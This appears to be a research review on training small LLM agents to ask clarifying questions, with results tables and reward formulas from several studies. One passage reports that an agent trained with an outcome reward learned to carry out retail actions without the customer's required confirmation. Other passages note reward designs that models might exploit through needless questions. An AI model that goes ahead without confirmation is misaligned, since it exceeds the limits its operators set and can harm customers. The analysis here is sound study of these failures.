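Bao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, with either clear or partly hidden replies, then tested each agent with both kinds of reply. They used τ²-bench's retail tasks and ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The table shows the 4B model's success rates.

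| Replies during training | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Clear | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% hidden | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% hidden | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

The agent trained with clear replies lost 12.7 points on τ²-bench and 10.9 points on ToolWOZ when 40% of the sentences in the replies were hidden. Training with hidden sentences didn't reliably recover these points. On τ²-bench, agents trained that way lost less when sentences were hidden, but mainly because they scored lower with clear replies to begin with. On ToolWOZ, the agent trained with 20% of sentences hidden beat the one trained with clear replies by 2.5 points in the hardest test. That difference is too small to mean much, since three training runs with identical settings differed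 by as much as 6.1 points. Training on a mix of hiding levels, or hiding more sentences as training went on, didn't clearly help either.

These results are noisy and come from small models, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, they are evidence against the idea that an agent will learn to cope with incomplete answers if it gets enough of them.

### One good question or many

To get the agent to ask for missing information, Bao and colleagues added a warning to the ToolWOZ prompt that replies might be incomplete, and an instruction to ask the customer to repeat them before making a call. The agent then asked five times as often after a hidden sentence. With 40% of sentences hidden, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the one trained with clear replies, but both changes are within the noise.

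They then took 150 ToolWOZ conversations at a point where a useful detail seemed to have disappeared, and continued each one from there in several ways.

| Change made at that point | Gain in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Restore the user's original reply | 11.0 |
| Have the agent ask the user to repeat, once | 4.5 |
| Have the agent ask whenever something is hidden | 1.3 |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 1.5 |

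A single well-timed request recovered 41% of the hidden reply's value, while asking every time recovered only 12%. Many hidden sentences are thanks or small talk, and asking about them uses up some of the 16 turns an agent gets in ToolWOZ.

The 41% is probably too high for missing booking details. Bao and colleagues checked their labels and found that no required detail had been hidden in 39 of the 150 conversations. One request recovered 25% in the 105 conversations with correct labels and 94% in those 39, perhaps because the missing information there was a preference that the customer could easily repeat.

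On τ²-bench, the agent already usually asked for missing information that it obviously needed. During training with 40% hidden, it asked in 76% of the cases where an order number, email address or similar value disappeared, and 94% of these gaps closed. Conversations where such a gap stayed open scored 28.9 points lower, but they were only 2.8% of the total, so they account for roughly 0.8 of the 12.7 points.

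The agents also had trouble telling what was missing. When Bao and colleagues asked the 4B models which booking details the customer hadn't given, the models listed 62–65% of the missing details, but also 53–58% of those the customer had given. The much larger gpt-oss-120b listed 75% of the missing details and only 2% of the others. The faulty labels affect these figures too, but the difference is big enough to suggest that a stronger agent would have made better use of its questions.

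### Going ahead without a "yes"

In the same study, Bao and colleagues measured how training with an outcome reward affects whether an agent waits for the customer's confirmation, which the retail policy requires but the score doesn't check. When the customer's "yes" was among the hidden sentences, the untrained 4B agent asked again in 74% of cases and went ahead in 18%. After reinforcement learning with clear replies, it went ahead in 78%.

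The trained agent had learned to treat almost any reply as approval, even though the hidden sentence could just as well have been "No, the glass one." Bao and colleagues don't report how many such cases they had, and they tested this on one small model in one domain. But the change is large and in the direction we would expect from a score that ignores confirmation.

### Giving credit to the right turn

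Bao and colleagues also propose a training method, STAGPO, that deals with a problem described earlier, that one score for the whole episode can't separate a good question from a later mistake. Before each action, the agent writes a private note on what the task needs, what is still missing and what its latest tool calls returned. The method uses these notes to find turns from different attempts at the same task where the agent was in the same situation, and compares how things went from there. The credit for such a turn is

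A = A_episode + (G − Ḡ) / σ

where A_episode is the usual credit for the whole attempt and σ is the spread of rewards across attempts at the task. G is the attempt's final reward multiplied by 0.95 for each turn that remained, and Ḡ is the average G of the turns in the group.

For example, suppose four of eight attempts at a restaurant booking succeed, so σ is 0.5 and A_episode is +1 or −1. Three attempts reach a point where the day is missing. In two of them, the agent asks for the day and succeeds three and five turns later, so G is 0.86 and 0.77. In the third, the agent books without the day and fails, so G is 0. The average G is 0.54. The two questions get total credits of +1.63 and +1.46, and the guess gets −2.09. With ordinary training they would get +1, +1 and −1.

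When 40% of sentences were hidden on ToolWOZ, the 4B agent scored 81.5% with STAGPO and 74.8% with ordinary training, and the 2B agent scored 76.8% and 72.0%. The 2B agent trained with STAGPO asked more questions than agents trained with several other methods, yet needed fewer replies from the user. On τ²-bench, the 2B agent's score rose from 24.0% to 40.6%, but the 4B agent's rose by only 3.5 points.

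Some of this gain comes from the brief fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own successful conversations that preceded STAGPO but not ordinary training. With the same fine-tuning first, ordinary training brought the 4B agent to 77.2% on ToolWOZ, 4.3 points below STAGPO. Without it, STAGPO brought the 2B agent to only 67.1%, below ordinary training.

A 4B agent trained with STAGPO only on clear replies scored 80.8% when 40% of the sentences were hidden, almost as high as the agent trained with hidden sentences. So assigning credit to individual turns more accurately seems to have mattered more than practice with a difficult user.

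### A lost reply is not an incomplete request

In this experiment, the user has already given the detail and believes the agent has it, whereas an underspecified request never contained it. When a customer writes "return the water bottle" without saying which one, there is no "inaudible" marker, so the agent has to notice that something is missing. This should make real omissions harder to handle than hidden sentences.

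But questions may help more once the agent notices that information is missing. Claude Opus 4.5 solved far more tasks when it could ask about details that Pu and colleagues had removed from the request itself. So the finding that more questions didn't help applies to small agents with a poor connection to the user, and we shouldn't extend it to requests that were incomplete from the start.

### The case for cooperative users

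Simulated users who answer clearly are still useful because they are cheap and developers can rerun them as often as they like. Bao and colleagues analysed 5,210 conversations from a single training run and continued others several times from the same point. This wouldn't work with a real person, who would remember the first attempt.

A cooperative user also makes the score easier to interpret, since an agent that asks the right question is less likely to fail because the user answered wrongly. *MultiVerse* therefore limits its simulated user to answering questions about a short list of details, so that reviewers can check each reply.

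The simulated user in *BehaviorPilot* is cooperative but leaves something out of its first message, so the agent has a reason to ask and gets a reliable answer when it does. This seems more useful for teaching agents to ask than a rude or confused user would be.

Testing with simulated users alone won't show how an agent copes with people who misremember things or ignore its questions. For that, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard ones to see whether the agents' ranking holds.

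## What happens when asking is rewarded directly?

When training rewards questions directly, small models get better at finding out what they need to know, but some also learn to ask when they already have that information. Rewarding every question would encourage pointless ones, so researchers have looked for ways to reward only useful questions.

### Grading the question

Acikgoz and colleagues have a judge grade the question itself. Their method, SpeakRL, scores each response as

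R = R_format + R_clarify

R_format is 1 if the model puts its private reasoning and then its question inside the right markers. R_clarify is the judge's grade for the question, based on criteria such as relevance, clarity and whether it moves the task forward. The model gets no reward for completing the task.

One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 25,000 synthetic conversations about tasks such as booking trains and restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations to contain ambiguities. The study then tested the trained model with a simulated user.

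| Method | Tasks completed | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Preference training | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |

The preference training used pairs of conversations with the same goal, one where the agent asked and succeeded and one where it didn't ask and failed. This worked about as well as SpeakRL, so the judge's grades may have mattered less than a clear contrast between asking and not asking.

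The reward also has the weakness that asking nearly always earns more than not asking, because a response without a question gets no grade from the judge and at most part of the format score. The test conversations got shorter, which suggests that the model didn't exploit this much. But Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalise needless questions, and that they drew the training and test tasks from the same part of one dataset.

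### Charging for the user's time

Other methods discourage questions. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds eight practice environments in which an agent earns points for making progress with a simulated user. In one, the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of. It earns a point for a correct guess but nothing for the questions leading up to it.

When each turn got credit only for the points it earned itself, training collapsed, because the questions that made a correct guess possible counted as worthless. It worked better to give every turn in an episode the same credit, using a total that shrinks with time:

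R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the number of points earned on the first turn, and so on, and γ is again a discount below 1. If γ is 0.9, a correct guess is worth 0.81 on the third turn and 0.59 on the sixth. Each question therefore reduces the agent's later reward by 10%, so it is worth asking only if it raises the expected later reward, before discounting, by more than about 11%.

Qian and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way. The 8B model averaged 0.565 across the environments, compared with 0.508 when they just added up the points, and the 4B model averaged 0.527, compared with 0.466. They had first trained both models to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. Without this step, reinforcement learning levelled off early, as we'd expect if the untrained models seldom asked anything useful.

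Sun and colleagues charge for effort instead of time. In their method, PPP, the first of the two extra terms in the reward depends on how hard the agent's questions are for the user:

- The agent gains 0.05 if the user can answer all its questions from the original, precise request.
- It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't or won't answer.
- It loses 0.5 for each question that makes the user do extra work, such as reading through the code.

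The second term rewards following the user's preferences.

A successful episode with one question of the last kind scores about 0.5 instead of 1, so such a question has to roughly double the chance of success to be worth asking. But the published formula also limits an episode's total to between 0 and 1, so an agent that is going to fail anyway loses little by asking bad questions.

Without the effort term, the agent used questions well in 37.8% of software episodes, compared with 75.6% under the full reward. During training with the full reward, the average number of questions per session rose from about 0.5 to 1.2, and most were easy to answer. Questions the user couldn't answer became more common at first and then rarer. When the effort term was left out, the agent asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible to answer.

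PPP also taught the agent when to ask. The share of requests on which it asked for clarification rose from 50% to 100% for vague software requests and from 51% to 85% for research tasks, but it seldom asked about precise requests. Only one in thirteen training examples was precise, so a fairly small share of precise requests may be enough to prevent constant questioning.

### Questions the user can answer

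A programmer who reports a bug can usually provide the error message, but may not know what order the program's internal components run in. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask for information that the user is likely to have and that helps fix the bug. It asks all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work.

They first measured which details matter most by removing different kinds of information from bug reports and running the agent on 700 of the altered reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error seemed to matter most, followed by hints about how to write the fix, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm this order.

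The reward is the average of four scores:

R = (r_new + r_varied + r_answerable + r_relevant) / 4

The first score falls if the bug report already answers the questions. The second falls if the questions resemble each other or questions about other bugs. The third is the share of questions that the full report answers, and the fourth gives more weight to the kinds of detail that mattered most. A set of questions that fails any check gets no reward and isn't checked further. Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't use task success as the reward, because running the coding agent for every set of questions would have cost too much.

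They trained Qwen3-8B, first by imitation and then with this reward, and tested it on 250 incomplete bug reports.

| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
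| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No questions, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed about as many bugs as GPT-5 (three more) while asking 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the performance the agent had lost because of missing information. About 26% of its questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

It still asked many questions the user couldn't answer. Only about 37% of the questions from either model had an answer in the full report. Removing the answerability score from the reward lowered this share only to 34%, but eliminated nearly all of the improvement in bugs fixed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think unanswerable questions distract the coding agent, but such a small change in their share doesn't obviously explain such a large loss.

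### Measuring what the answer reveals

Instead of grading a question, a developer can check whether the answer helped. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, the clarifier, which can put a question to the customer after each of the agent's tool calls. Its reward is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L

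G is a written statement of what the customer really wants, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. P(G | …) is the probability that the clarifier, given that text, would write G word for word. L is the length of G in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the correct goal more likely and zero if the clarifier doesn't ask.

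Suppose the customer wants to return the glass water bottle, and stating this goal takes 10 tokens. Before any question, the clarifier assigns it a probability of 0.20.

| Question | Answer | Probability afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The steel one or the glass one?" | "The glass one." | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| "Can you tell me more?" | "What do you need to know?" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Was it a gift?" | "No." | 0.18 | −0.01 |
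| None | None | 0.20 | 0 |

The first reward is log(0.90/0.20)/10, or about 0.15. The third is slightly negative because an irrelevant exchange can lower the probability the model assigns to the right goal.

The vague question gets no reward only because this customer doesn't volunteer anything. A more helpful customer might answer "Can you tell me more?" with "I want to return the glass bottle", and the vague question would then get the same reward as the precise one. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a strict simulated user that gives details only when the question is specific and relevant.

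Like an outcome reward, this information-gain reward gives an agent little reason to ask for confirmation or permission once it has understood what the user wants. Suppose the clarifier gives the right goal a probability of 0.90, asks "You'd like to return the glass one, is that right?" and the user says yes. If the probability rises to 0.95, the reward is only 0.005.

Deng and colleagues trained a Qwen3-1.7B clarifier on τ-bench's retail tasks. They tested it with a Qwen3-8B agent on other retail tasks and on the airline tasks, which the clarifier had not been trained on.

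| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Clarifier calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's grades | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The judge's grades, a reward much like SpeakRL's, helped on retail tasks but hurt on the unfamiliar airline tasks. Information gain helped on both, with far fewer calls than the untrained clarifier made. The differences are small, though, with gains over the untrained clarifier of about two of the 115 retail tasks and two of the 50 airline tasks.

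The agent was also too weak to benefit much from better information. Even when it got the customer's full goal at the start, it succeeded in only 20% of the retail tasks and 16% of the airline ones. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the trained clarifier raised average success from 33.3% to 39.7%. An untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier did almost as well, at 39.6%, but needed 2.7 calls per task instead of 0.7. So with a strong agent, the main benefit of the training was that customers answered fewer questions.

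Deng and colleagues also trained a clarifier to maximise log P(G | x, Q, A) without subtracting the starting value, and it did much worse, at 15.6% on retail and 10.0% on airline. This is puzzling because their training compares several possible questions at the same point in a conversation, and these all share the same starting value. Subtracting it changes every reward by the same amount, so it should not affect how each reward compares with the group's average. The gap may reflect how the code treats not asking, or it may be chance, in which case the other differences in the table could be chance too.

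### A bonus for knowing when to ask

Information gain rewards a good question but doesn't penalise an agent for guessing when it should have asked. CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), adds a signed bonus to address this. It uses questions that people have already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

| Question | Model asks for clarification | Model answers straight away |
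|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus favours asking because answering a clear question earns zero. If the model assigns probability p to a question being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average and answering earns −0.3p, so asking is better whenever p is above 1/3. If answering a clear question earned +0.3 instead, the threshold would be 1/2.

CIGAsk also rewards the final answer and the information gained from each reply, but it measures this gain differently from Deng and colleagues. It compares the conversation with and without the user's reply but keeps the model's question in both versions, so the model can't gain reward by putting a lucky guess in the question. It also calculates the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure doesn't change during training. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained instead,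 it asked for clarification on only 23.3% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87.3% with the frozen copy.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about company accounts. One question was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. Before training with CIGAsk, the model asked "Could you provide more context?", got no useful information from the reply, and gave a wrong total. After training, it asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

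The next table shows what each part of the reward adds. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's wording matches the correct answer.

| Reward | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

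Before this training, the model never asked for clarification, and rewarding only the answer barely changed that. The bonus had by far the largest effect on how often it asked. Information gain made the questions more useful, raising the answer score after a clarifying question from 0.700 to 0.768.

But the fully trained model also asked for clarification on about a quarter of the clear questions. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. Around 60% of its requests would be needless. The answer score doesn't reflect these needless requests, because the simulated user patiently replies every time.

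The same training produced a much more selective model when Li and colleagues started from Gemma-2-9B. It asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones, so fewer than a fifth of its requests would be needless. The bonus therefore doesn't always cause over-asking, but a developer would have to check for it with each new model. All these figures come from single training runs.

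### Losing the second question

Some requests need more than one question, and an agent can lose the habit of asking the second one during training. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies this in a shopping game. A customer refers to something like "that jacket", and the agent has to work out which of several items they mean. It can ask up to three questions about attributes such as price, brand or position. A correct answer adds 1 to the agent's reward, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

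Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked a question in 52% of the cases where only one item was possible and in 26% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as whether to add the item to the cart. After training to imitate an ideal questioner that knew the right answer, it asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the others, and earned an average reward of 0.938. Part of this is easy in the game because the agent sees the list of possible items and can tell when there is more than one.

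Khebour and Krishnaswamy then continued training the agent with reinforcement learning in five runs, giving it one score per episode. In one run, the agent stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more, and its average reward had fallen to 0.881.

The penalty for asking doesn't explain this. With two jackets left, guessing earns 0 on average, while a question that identifies the right one earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. But fewer than one in ten training episodes needed a second question, so the agent had few chances to learn its value, and a single score for the episode doesn't show which question helped. The paper doesn't test this explanation. On a smaller set of cases, the paper's averages imply that one of the five runs never asked a question. This is hard to reconcile with the main test,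 in which all five runs asked in every ambiguous case.

A different training method with the same reward avoided the problem. Khebour and Krishnaswamy froze the model that had learned by imitation and had it write both a question and an answer at each turn. They trained a separate component, called BACE, only to choose between the two. All five runs earned about 0.940. This is hardly better than imitation alone, but imitation requires someone to work out the ideal question at every step. BACE needed those questions only for the model it started from.

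### What each method needs

Each of these methods needs something that an ordinary pipeline doesn't have.

| Method | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|
| SpeakRL | A judge for every question, and conversations with known ambiguities |
| UserRL | Points for partial progress during the episode |
| PPP | A precise version of every vague request, and a way to grade the user's effort |
| CLARITI | The full version of every bug report, and estimates of which details matter |
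| Information gain (Deng and colleagues) | A written statement of the user's goal, and a strict simulated user |
| CIGAsk | The correct answer, and a label for whether each question is ambiguous |
| BACE | A list of the possible items, and a user who always answers truthfully |

Simulation already provides some of this information. A pipeline like τ-bench's includes the user's goal in the hidden instruction. A developer who makes requests incomplete by deleting details, as the K2-Horizon team does, knows which requests are incomplete without anyone labeling them. Real customers' requests don't come with a stated goal or a record of what is missing, so these methods are harder to apply to recorded conversations.

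The rewards also depend on the quality of this extra information. In τ-bench's flawed "pay with the credit card" tasks, information gain would give no reward for sensibly asking which card to use, because the written goal doesn't identify one and the answer wouldn't make that goal more probable. The quality of the simulated user matters too. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3B model as the user, the trained model asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. In a check of eight cases, the 3B user gave an answer consistent with its own intent only once.

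### Do the gains carry over?

The evidence for transfer is encouraging but limited. It includes the airline result from Deng and colleagues and a test by Qian and colleagues, who kept three of their eight environments out of training. On two of these, where the agent mainly has to ask the user questions, the 4B model improved from 1.740 to 1.808 and from 0.488 to 0.610. It didn't improve on either when the reward was the plain total of points. Each test had only about 40 tasks.

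Sun and colleagues trained their agent to find the functions that needed changing and then tested it on fixing the whole bug. It asked an average of 1.8 questions per task, up from 0.1. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests but fell from 55.8% to about 53% on precise ones. The agent also did well with four simulated users it hadn't trained with, and learned to follow kinds of preference that weren't in its training.

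Most of CIGAsk's results on other datasets come from models trained separately on each one. Li and colleagues also gave the model trained on company accounts two sets of general-knowledge questions, and it asked for clarification on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other. This shows that the model didn't start asking for clarification on everything, but it doesn't show that the model would notice an incomplete request in a new setting.

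Only Qian and colleagues tested their trained agents with real people, in two guessing games. In one, the 4B model succeeded 78% of the time with people and 61% with GPT-4o as the user. The people treated it as a cooperative game and gave hints that GPT-4o didn't, such as that an event was in the past, "but not that far". Customers trying to return an item may give fewer hints.
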